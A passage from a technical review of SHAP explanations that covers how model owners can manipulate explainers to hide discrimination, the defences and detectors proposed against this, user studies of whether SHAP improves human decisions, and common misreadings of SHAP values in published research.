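People who measure stability assume that everyone involved wants an accurate explanation. An auditor checking a lender for discrimination can't assume this, because the lender owns the model and may also supply the background data and report the results.

### The 2020 result and its replications

The best-known test is *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020). It used a recidivism classifier that decided by race alone, with COMPAS records on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. After the manipulation, an irrelevant feature replaced race as the top-ranked feature in 84% of SHAP explanations and 100% of LIME explanations. The manipulation relied on the unrealistic inputs that marginal SHAP feeds to a model.

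Later work confirms the effect but not its exact size. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical results on COMPAS, though mostly from running the original code. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports ten experiments on recidivism and credit data in which, with one exception, SHAP and LIME ranked the hidden feature first in at most 5% of cases. The effect was weaker in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021), where SHAP still ranked race first in 43% of cases in a version of the COMPAS test, compared with about 16% in 2020. These studies all used models that researchers built, so they are not evidence that any company has manipulated explanations this way.

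An auditor who explains many predictions is more likely to detect the use of race than these percentages suggest. If race ranks first in 16% of explanations, explaining the predictions for 20 randomly chosen defendants gives a 97% chance of seeing it ranked first at least once. At 5%, the chance is 64%. If the owner says the model ignores race, a single marginal SHAP value for race that is clearly too large to be estimation error is reason to investigate.

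A series of explanations without race in them doesn't show that a model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no explanation computed after training can certify that a model treats groups by the same criteria, because observed data alone can't show what would happen if only the protected attribute changed. This is a good argument against using SHAP as a certificate of fairness, but SHAP can still expose an unfair model.

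### Why the theorem offers no protection

The uniqueness theorem applies to the chosen value function and the outputs the explainer receives, whether or not those outputs reflect how the model treats real people.

Suppose the two features that always match in the earlier copied-feature example are race and district in a lender's records. A model that outputs the race field and a model that outputs the district field make the same decision about every real applicant. For an applicant with a 1 in both fields, marginal SHAP gives 1/2 to race and nothing to district in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

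Both explanations have all three properties. Their attributions add up, as local accuracy requires. Missingness holds automatically because no feature is absent. Race's attribution can fall from 1/2 to 0 without violating consistency because its marginal contributions fell too. The zero is correct, even though the second model treats every real applicant exactly as the first does.

Each attribution in a manipulated explanation can be the exact Shapley value for the outputs that the explainer received, so sampling more coalitions doesn't help. Local accuracy slightly hindered an attack tested in 2020, because it forces credit taken from race to go to other features. Slack and colleagues believe this is why a version with two irrelevant features displaced race in only 67% of COMPAS cases.

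### Whom the auditor has to trust

An auditor who queries a model has to trust its owner to return the same answers that real applicants would get. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare this danger to the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner in tests than on the road.

Manipulated background data can make an explanation misleading even if nobody has tampered with the model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) that misleading background data could cut a sensitive feature's attribution by up to 90% without an audit's statistical checks detecting it.

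In this scenario, the auditor has already found a gap in outcomes between two groups. The company replies that legitimate features account for the gap, and the auditor uses SHAP to check. Suppose a lender approves 40% of women and 60% of men, and a calculation without manipulation attributes 15 points of the 20-point gap to sex. Manipulation that cut this attribution by 90% would leave 1.5 points for sex and 18.5 for features such as income and job history. The attributions would still add up to 20 points, and they would appear to support the company's claim.

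The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the background rows at random instead of accepting the company's selection. Laberge and colleagues assume that privacy concerns prevent the company from sharing all its data, but the auditor can still choose which small sample the company shares.

An auditor who receives finished explanations has to trust whoever reports them. In an experiment with 200 participants, *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2022) found that altered explanations of text classifications could fool people. Machine-learning methods detected even minor alterations with more than 80% accuracy, given enough knowledge of the subject. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, a method for neural networks, so the figures may not apply to SHAP. SHAP values can be checked more simply by recomputing them.

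### Focused sampling

Most of the defences deal with an untrustworthy owner. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried to make SHAP's inputs harder to distinguish from real cases by replacing the usual background data with rows from a generator that learns how the features vary together.

Of the three generators tested, the one based on a collection of random trees worked best for SHAP. The table shows how often SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first, so higher is better. The last column gives the results when the manipulator had prepared for this defence.

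| Data set and sensitive feature | Ordinary SHAP | Focused sampling | Focused sampling, anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: race | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| German Credit: gender | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime: share of white residents | 18% | 24% | 0% |

For SHAP, the claim in the paper's abstract that better sampling "prevents malicious manipulations" is close to true only on COMPAS, and only if the manipulator doesn't expect the defence. A version that generates rows near the explained case did better on Communities and Crime, at 65%, but fell to 2.5% when the manipulator expected the tree-based generator. The researchers suggest that SHAP remains vulnerable because it still mixes generated values with the person's own, which can produce unrealistic combinations.

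The last column makes the defence look worse than it is, because a model designed to evade it has to discriminate less often. In a further test on COMPAS, a model designed to fool ordinary SHAP applied the race-only rule to 80% of defendants, while one designed to fool focused sampling applied it to 43%. Among the defendants to whom the second model applied the rule, SHAP ranked race first in 42% of cases, so focused sampling still didn't expose most of the discrimination.

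The choice of estimator also matters. Without any new generator, the sampling method that Štrumbelj and Kononenko developed before SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in 77% of cases on COMPAS and 67% on German Credit, possibly because it fills in absent features from real rows, whereas the SHAP tests used cluster centres. On Communities and Crime, however, it ranked the sensitive feature first in only 8% of cases.

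### Detecting a manipulated model

Another approach is to look for signs of manipulation before relying on any explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, designed a test that needs only the model's final decisions:

1. Collect realistic records and ask the model for a decision on each.
2. For any other input, find the 15 most similar records and check whether the model made the same decision about them.
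3. Compare the results for realistic inputs with those for the inputs SHAP uses. If the model disagrees with its own decisions on similar records much more often for SHAP's inputs, it may be treating the explainer differently.

The score for an input is

d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same decision, and d_other is the distance to the farthest with a different one. If these distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75. If they are 3 and 1, it is 0.25, which is more suspicious.

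The test was tried on the same three data sets, with five manipulated models and three unmanipulated ones. For SHAP, it caught every manipulated model and raised no false alarms at any detection threshold from 0 to 0.12. For LIME, it did so only at thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12, a range so narrow that an auditor would have been unlikely to pick a threshold within it in advance.

The software can also use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding suspicious inputs and drawing new ones until it has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the rank correlation between SHAP's ordering of the features and the model's actual use of them. On German Credit, the repair raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.27, slightly above the 0.24 for a model that had not been manipulated. On COMPAS, where the manipulation had done less damage, it rose from 0.24 to 0.28.

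These results provide little evidence about false alarms in practice, because all the models consisted of simple rules. A neural network that has not been manipulated can still behave erratically on unrealistic inputs, and the test might flag that as manipulation. The auditor also needs realistic records, which can be expensive to collect, and has to send many queries without arousing suspicion. The study did not cover owners who manipulate only some of the time.

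Carmichael and Scheirer also describe Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares a person with similar people instead of the whole population. It reduces the effect of the 2020 manipulation, but they say it is unclear how good its explanations are otherwise. Its explanations also mean something different, since a feature that distinguishes someone from the population may not distinguish them from similar people.

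### Conditional SHAP as a defence

In theory, conditional SHAP is a stronger defence than focused sampling, because its exact values don't depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. If a manipulated model and an openly discriminatory one agree on every realistic input, their exact conditional SHAP values are identical.

But conditional SHAP cannot distinguish race from a field that matches it perfectly. In the example with matching fields for race and district, it gives each field a value of 1/4 for both models, so the auditor would learn that decisions follow race but not which field the model uses.

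Neither Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja nor Carmichael and Scheirer tested conditional SHAP. The closest evidence comes from Frye and colleagues, who retrained an income model. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations before and after retraining, even though the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. This is encouraging, but exact conditional values are rarely available, and a poor estimate could bring back the unrealistic inputs that conditional SHAP is supposed to avoid.

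### SHLIME and Rule of Thumb

Chauhan and colleagues proposed SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's SHAP value by its LIME value, because the two methods fail differently. As a manipulation becomes more accurate, SHAP gets gradually worse, while LIME keeps working for longer and then fails abruptly. On COMPAS, SHLIME scored above 0.8 for finding race over a wider range of manipulation accuracy than either method alone, and then declined gradually.

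SHLIME multiplies LIME and SHAP values, which is a poor way to combine them. If LIME gives race 0, the product is 0 even when SHAP gives race a large value. Slack and colleagues found that models prepared to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, so SHAP alone would do better in such a case. Multiplying also loses the signs, since −0.4 times −0.4 is +0.16. SHAP values can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1, which would make them suitable as scaling factors. The products don't add up to anything meaningful, so SHLIME lacks local accuracy.

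Rule of Thumb avoids the problem of artificial inputs by never sending any to the model. It learns from recorded inputs and decisions how much each feature's value should change a guess about the decision. During training it leaves out random sets of features so that it can guess from partial information. In the ten experiments where SHAP and LIME mostly failed, it ranked the hidden feature first more than 89% of the time, and in six of them every time.

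When an auditor can't query a model at all, the usual workaround is to train a stand-in model on the recorded decisions and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues tried this with data from an earlier audit of Amazon's product rankings. Two stand-ins were both 69% accurate but had noticeably different SHAP explanations, so Amazon or its critics could have disputed either one. Rule of Thumb is useful in such cases because it doesn't need a stand-in. It identified whether a product was one of Amazon's own brands as the most important feature, and also gave weight to whether Amazon was the seller.

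However, a feature that predicts a decision need not be one that the model uses, so Rule of Thumb can't tell race from a close stand-in any better than conditional SHAP can. Because it adds up a separate effect for each feature, it can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a model approves applicants from one group in the north and from the other group in the south, and the groups and regions are equally common and unrelated. Neither group nor region alone helps predict the decision, so both would get zero. The method also depends on the records being genuine and representative, so it matters who supplied them.

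Researchers tested the detector, SHLIME and Rule of Thumb only against the kind of manipulation each was designed to counter. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a manipulation built for SHLIME. Only focused sampling has been tested against a manipulator who expected it, and its success rate on COMPAS fell from 93% to 20%. The high figures for the other defences may fall just as far under such a test.

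### Comparing outcomes between groups

An auditor can often find discrimination without any explanation, by comparing how often the model rates each group high-risk. The manipulated COMPAS model in the 2020 test followed the race-only rule for 91% of held-out defendants. If it had followed the rule for all of them, the gap between the groups' high-risk rates would have been 100 percentage points. About half the defendants in the data are Black, so even if all the exceptions fell in one group, the gap would be more than 80 points. The model prepared for focused sampling would be harder to catch, but if it applied the rule to 43% of each group and ignored race otherwise, the gap would still be 43 points.

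Popoola and Sheppard set out several measures that an auditor can compute from decisions and group membership:

- Statistical parity compares the share of each group that gets a favourable decision.
- Equal opportunity compares this share among people who turned out to deserve it, such as borrowers who repaid.
- Equalized odds also compares it among people who did not.
- Predictive parity asks whether a favourable decision is equally likely to be right in each group.

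If one group repays more often than another, a lender generally can't satisfy all of these measures at once, so the auditor has to choose among them before seeing the results.

The comparison depends on the quality of the records, so ideally the auditor collects real decisions from applicants or draws a random sample from the owner's complete files. With 200 decisions per group and approval rates near 50%, the gap has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a crude rule but not a subtle preference. This approach also suits regulators with limited access. According to Rawal and colleagues, Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act lets regulators see a system's outputs on existing data but does not always let them query it with new inputs.

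A gap in approval rates isn't enough to establish its cause. The removal firm that Datta and colleagues imagined approved fewer women because it selected for lifting ability, not gender. To investigate the cause, the auditor can compare people with similar relevant qualifications, or submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the sensitive feature. These pairs should go through the same channel as other applications, so that the owner can't tell which ones are part of the audit. Equal overall rates can also hide opposite gaps, as in the model that favours one group in the north and the other in the south, so the auditor should repeat the comparison within regions and other subgroups.

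## Experiments with people who use SHAP explanations

Even an exact, honestly reported explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers have tested whether SHAP explanations help online workers, students, fraud analysts and doctors. Many participants liked the explanations, and some felt surer of their decisions. But the experiments that separate the effect of SHAP from the effect of the model's prediction have not shown that SHAP improves those decisions.

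### Dividing credit in two short stories

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee reported a small survey of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In one problem, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people read about three men who won money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men got five, four and zero questions right, so they won $5.

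The Shapley value gives the first man $3, the second $2 and the third nothing. The second man would have won $4 alone but adds nothing once the first man is there, so his average contribution is $2. Lundberg and Lee compared the participants' most common answer with SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, an older method for neural networks. SHAP matched it much better than the other two.

The sickness problem is a weak test, because any rule that treats the two symptoms alike and shares out the whole score gives each symptom 1. The prize-money problem is a better test, because an equal split would have given each man $1.67. But the paper shows only the most common answer, not how many people gave it.

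Both problems test whether people's idea of a fair division matches the Shapley value when they already know exactly how the total is produced. Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation should match the explanations of people who understand the model. But a loan officer wants an explanation of a model made of 2,000 decision trees because the officer does not understand it. The survey therefore provides no evidence that SHAP values help people understand a complex model or catch its mistakes.

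### Eight versions of SHAP and 3,735 case reviews

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP on the kind of decision it is meant to support. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from real card payments and from four public data sets on maternal health, credit and income.

For each case, participants saw the data and the model's risk score. Most cases also came with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. If there was an explanation, they also rated it as clear or confusing.

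The study assigned the SHAP versions at random and included a control condition with no explanation. Participants did not know which version they were seeing. Each person worked under several conditions, so a few unusually good reviewers could not easily distort the comparison. The analysis also adjusted for case difficulty and participants' experience.

Besides the baseline, marginal and conditional versions, the team tested three less common ways of filling in absent features. Uniform SHAP treats all values as equally likely, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2010. Counterfactual SHAP takes values from an altered case that would get a different prediction, and filtered conditional SHAP uses only background rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

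The table gives each version's effect, with 95% intervals calculated from the published estimates and standard errors. The first three results columns compare each version with no explanation, and the last compares it with the average explanation. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Version | Odds of a correct decision | Median time | Odds of higher confidence | Odds of a "clear" rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
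| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal, whole rows | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
| Marginal, separate draws | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
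| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

No version measurably improved accuracy, and none made the typical review faster. The baseline of zeros slowed it by 16%.

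The accuracy intervals are wide, though, so the study's failure to find an improvement doesn't show that there is none. If reviewers made the right decision 70% of the time without an explanation, the interval with whole-row marginal SHAP would run from about 55% to 72%, which leaves little room for a benefit. With separate draws, it would run from about 65% to 80%, so a useful gain remains possible.

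All eight estimates for confidence are above 1, but only four of the intervals exclude 1, and neither form of marginal SHAP, the library's usual version, is among those four. The abstract's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore too strong. The evidence is good for conditional SHAP, counterfactual SHAP and the baseline of averages, whose effects would remain significant after correction for eight comparisons.

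Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, because confidence rose but accuracy did not. A more direct test would compare how often reviewers accept a wrong prediction with and without an explanation.

### Scores that did not predict what reviewers thought

Researchers usually evaluate explanations with automated scores, without asking anyone to use them. One common score measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers as features are added back in order of importance. Another measures how quickly it falls as features are removed in that order. A third measures sparsity, which is how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, on the theory that short explanations are easier to read.

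Oliveira e Silva and colleagues computed these scores for all eight versions. Three of them show how badly the scores matched the reviewers' opinions:

| Version | Adding features (higher is better) | Removing features (lower is better) | Average sparsity rank (lower is sparser) | Odds of a "clear" rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered conditional | 0.95 | 0.18 | 2.15 | 0.68 |
| Baseline of zeros | 0.88 | 0.11 | 3.97 | 0.57 |
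| Marginal, separate draws | 0.75 | 0.16 | 4.98 | 1.52 |

Filtered conditional SHAP had the best score for adding features and gave the sparsest explanations, while SHAP with a baseline of zeros had the best score for removing features. Reviewers found these two versions the most confusing, and the version they found clearest had mediocre scores. Across individual cases, none of the standard scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

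This is good evidence that the scores do not predict what readers will find clear. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because the team compared the scores with clarity and confidence, not with accuracy. No version reliably changed accuracy, so there was little difference in accuracy for a score to predict. If extra confidence is a danger, a score's ability to predict it would not be a strong reason to use that score.

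The study has other limits. Only five participants were professional analysts, and for four of the five data sets, fewer than one participant in seven said they knew the subject. Everyone used the same interface, so a different chart or a longer list of features might have worked better.

The SHAP values were also approximations, produced in a single step by neural networks trained for the purpose. The top feature matched the one from a much slower Kernel SHAP calculation in 80% of cases for whole-row marginal SHAP, but in only 63% for conditional and 53% for counterfactual SHAP. The last two were therefore the most likely to name the wrong top feature, yet they raised people's confidence the most, which is a little alarming. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between versions to how each version is defined, but approximation error could account for some of them.

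Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their mostly negative result does not obviously promote the company, but fraud detection needs near-instant explanations, and this determined which versions they tested. For example, they left out causal Shapley values partly because these take too long to compute.

### Earlier experiments with alerts and fraud

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) had already reported a negative result. In its two experiments, 159 people, mostly students, judged whether a model's positive predictions were correct. In the larger experiment, 102 undergraduates judged predictions that ten people earned more than $50,000, once with the model's confidence score and again after seeing SHAP values.

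Participants were right 59% of the time before seeing the SHAP values and 61% afterwards. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which looks for positive evidence that a difference is small, and found that this one was within five percentage points. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than the wide intervals from 2026 provide. But participants had already committed to an answer before seeing the SHAP values, and any who simply kept it would have made the two figures more similar.

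A second experiment, in which 57 people judged predictions about pupils' mathematics results, avoided this by showing each case only once. It also found no significant difference in the quality of answers, although SHAP did change how people reasoned. Large attributions drew attention to facts that people otherwise overlooked. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them.

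In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three professional fraud analysts real transactions that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. Half of the transactions were fraudulent.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and model score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, model score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

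The analysts worked faster with the model's score, but their accuracy fell to barely above chance. Adding SHAP appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy, but the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The analysts also went through the three stages in that order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also raised the number of transactions to 500 per condition and added random and irrelevant explanations as placebos.

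They also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, instead of accuracy. Accuracy gives a mistake on a $20 order the same weight as one on a $2,000 order, and it doesn't reflect that approving a fraud usually costs a retailer more than blocking an honest customer. With the new measure, they found no evidence that SHAP or either of two other explanation methods led to better decisions than the model's score alone.

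None of the three fraud studies shows a statistically reliable gain in decision quality from SHAP, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. However, Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro of Feedzai are authors of all three, so the studies are not independent.

### Why some medical trials report a benefit

Doctors have done better with SHAP in some recent trials. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked 20 physicians to predict whether immunotherapy would control patients' lung cancer. Each physician assessed ten patients, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP charts. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and the physicians correctly predicted 87% of the successful treatments, up from 72%.

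The gain is less impressive than it looks, because treatment controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients. A physician who predicted success for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. The published figures imply that the physicians correctly identified about 29% of the treatment failures without help and 24% with it. Much of the change came from the physicians predicting success more often.

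The trial also had no condition in which physicians saw the prediction without SHAP, so its results cannot separate the effect of the SHAP charts from that of the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier experiment by Lundberg's group, in which five anaesthetists became better at anticipating low blood oxygen. The cancer trial's results weakly suggest that the charts did not help physicians recognise bad advice. The physicians adopted correct suggestions 74.5% of the time, but the lung-cancer specialists also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones.

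He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested whether clinicians chose better insulin doses when they saw a model's dose alone or with an explanation. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers measured how far these were from the doses three specialists recommended. The average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the model's dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. Clinicians did significantly better with the dose and explanation than without help, but not significantly better than with the dose alone.

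Clinicians' confidence rose at every step, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. In ten more cases, the team secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, and the benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. The clinicians were evidently reading the explanations but could not always spot the faulty ones.

Instead of ordinary SHAP explanations, He and colleagues used a relative of the Shapley value that also credits pairs of features, and they constrained it to agree with medical guidelines and expert opinion. The constraint may make an explanation more useful to a junior doctor, but it can also hide departures from accepted practice that someone checking the model would want to see.

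The clearest benefit over showing a prediction alone comes from a different kind of explanation than SHAP. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of their success rates on melanomas and harmless lesions. With the explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, but 20 did worse.

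*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed two drugs. Suggestions from an AI system changed the doses they prescribed, but adding a simple list of important features had no further effect.

Most of the conflict between these results comes from what each trial compares. A useful prediction can improve decisions with or without an explanation, so trials that introduce both together tend to report favourable results. In the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. That count is hard to interpret for the same reason, because many of those studies compared doctors before and after receiving assistance.

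The effect of explanations probably also depends on the task. A dermatologist can look at a lesion and check whether the explanation fits it, but a fraud analyst who learns that the age of an account raised the risk score still doesn't know whether the customer is honest. The fraud experiments also used cases that were difficult for the model. No trial has tested this difference between tasks directly.

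### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Favourable opinions of SHAP are easy to find. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a 2026 paper on heart monitoring, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a prediction, but they had no other report to compare it with.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, based on interviews with cardiovascular staff, also reports strong support for SHAP. Many participants liked it because the explanations matched their clinical experience, though one clinician admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. Matching experience is a poor test of an explanation, both here and in the survey by Krishna and colleagues, where some people used it to choose between conflicting methods.

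*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that this habit can bias decisions. In its field experiment, one group of counsellors saw SHAP explanations of an algorithm's assessments and a control group did not. The paper concludes that explanations let the counsellors' prior beliefs back into the decision and gave them unwarranted confidence in some options.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP or a model designed to be readable. Despite their technical training, many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

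Asking people whether an explanation helped them is not a substitute for measuring it. Among the intensive-care doctors, those who said the explanations were useful were no more likely to have been influenced by them. The fraud analysts in the 2021 experiment gave their best ratings to TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models, although their accuracy was lower with it than with SHAP or LIME. (The differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance.)

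Using SHAP explanations doesn't show that people understand them either. When a hospital introduced software for scheduling nurses, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed its SHAP explanations, and those who used them more were more satisfied. But as *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* acknowledges, nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them.

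Some researchers test understanding by asking people to guess a model's output from an explanation. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name the object in an image. They were right 81.6% to 89.7% of the time with three versions of SHAP, and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, which highlights the most influential regions. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research in which success at this kind of guessing did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task.

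The way software presents an explanation can matter more than how it calculates it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. When the researchers accounted for format, Occlusion-1 kept its advantage only when it was written as text and SHAP was drawn as a chart, which suggests that participants mainly preferred text to charts.

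## SHAP in published research, lending and supervision

Researchers in other fields use SHAP to learn about customers, patients or borrowers, and lenders and insurers can use it to explain their decisions. The uniqueness theorem covers only how SHAP divides a model's prediction among its features. It does not establish that the model describes the world correctly or that a decision based on the model was right.

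### Attributions read as real-world effects

Many business researchers present SHAP values as findings about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and examined 150 that had used at least one of them to explain a model. Of these 150, 91% used SHAP. Sixty-three (42%) presented the explanations as facts about the data, for example by stating that a feature increases an outcome because its SHAP values were positive. Another 15% used wording that readers could take this way.

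The exact percentages depend on Ragodos and colleagues' judgement about which wording to count. But the practice was no rarer in leading journals, which published 76% of the 63 papers with such wording and 73% of all 150 papers.

To test such claims, they simulated 5,000 loan applicants and set the approval decisions with a linear formula plus noise. They trained a neural network on most of the data, and it predicted about 86% of the remaining decisions correctly. They compared its SHAP values for 100 applicants with the coefficients in the formula. SHAP did no better than random numbers at finding the direction of each feature's effect or ranking the features.

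The sign of an attribution can be misread, as the case of a simulated applicant called John shows. His largest attribution was positive and was for late payments. He had none, while the average applicant had about 12, so the attribution correctly reflects that his clean record helped him. Someone who read the positive sign as the effect of late payments would conclude that they improve an applicant's chances.

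John's marital status got a negative attribution, although the formula slightly favours married applicants. Comparing him with the average applicant can't explain this, because he is married and only half of the applicants are. The network probably learned the wrong direction for this feature, which matters little in the formula.

The team repeated the test on 100 simulated data sets with independent features and no noise. When there were more than 20 features, the signs were usually right less than half the time. The formula for linear models predicts a score near one half, because an attribution has the opposite sign to the coefficient whenever the feature's value is below average. Even SHAP values from a perfect model would fail this test. The test shows that individual SHAP values are not effects, but it does not show that they explain the model badly.

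The team divided each attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its average, to correct for the comparison with the average. In the loan simulation, this raised the typical rank correlation with the true coefficients from about 0 to about 0.6. But it made the signs less accurate for marriage and for having a cosigner, and some signs were still wrong when the network's predictions were almost perfect. The remaining errors come largely from the model, since a network can predict well without using the features the way the formula does.

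Ragodos and colleagues also tried the correction on real mortgage applications, where it improved the signs for all but two features. Nobody knows the true effects in those records, so they used the coefficients from a published regression as the benchmark. The improvement is therefore closer agreement with another model, which may be wrong.

Plotting one feature's attributions for many people is safer than relying on a single sign. In a linear model with a positive coefficient, the attributions rise with the feature's value, so the slope correctly shows the direction of the feature's effect in the model. The 2024 tests did not examine such plots. Even a correct slope describes only the model. A causal study is needed to find out whether changing the feature would change the outcome. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

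### Choosing features by their Shapley values

Analysts also use SHAP to select features, usually by ranking them by average absolute SHAP value and dropping those below a cut-off. This assumes that a feature with a high value is needed. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives a counterexample with three features in a chain. X₂ is X₁ plus random noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome.

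In this game, a coalition's worth is how much of the outcome's variance its features can predict. The Shapley values therefore describe how useful the features are in general, whereas a SHAP explanation describes their part in one prediction. If X₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1, X₁ alone predicts 1 unit of the outcome's variance, X₂ predicts 2 and X₃ predicts 3.

| Order | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
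|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

X₂ receives almost half as much credit as X₃ although it is redundant. The axioms allow this because X₂ adds 2 when it comes first, so it is not a null player. Marginal SHAP would give X₁ and X₂ zero if the trained model used only X₃, but a model trained on limited data may use all three.

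Zheng and Raskutti replace the average with the minimum, which keeps only X₃. They prove that this identifies redundant features if a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. That condition fails when features matter only in combination. In the earlier example of a lender that approves one group in the north and the other in the south, neither group nor region alone predicts the decision, so each has a minimum of zero and the method would drop both.

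A cut-off can also remove useful information, because similar features share credit. In the earlier example with a duplicated cough column, each copy got 13.3, so an analyst who dropped every feature below 20 would lose cough entirely.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) measured how reliably this type of selection works. They tested two relatives of SHAP that describe a whole model: Shapley effects, which divide up the variation in its output, and SAGE, which divides up its predictive performance. They resampled each of four simulated data sets 100 times and checked whether each method picked the same features each time and whether those features were the right ones. They compared the results with earlier ones for average absolute SHAP values.

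The table gives their stability scores, and a score above 0.75 counts as excellent. "Cases per feature" is the number of rows in the smaller class divided by the number of features.

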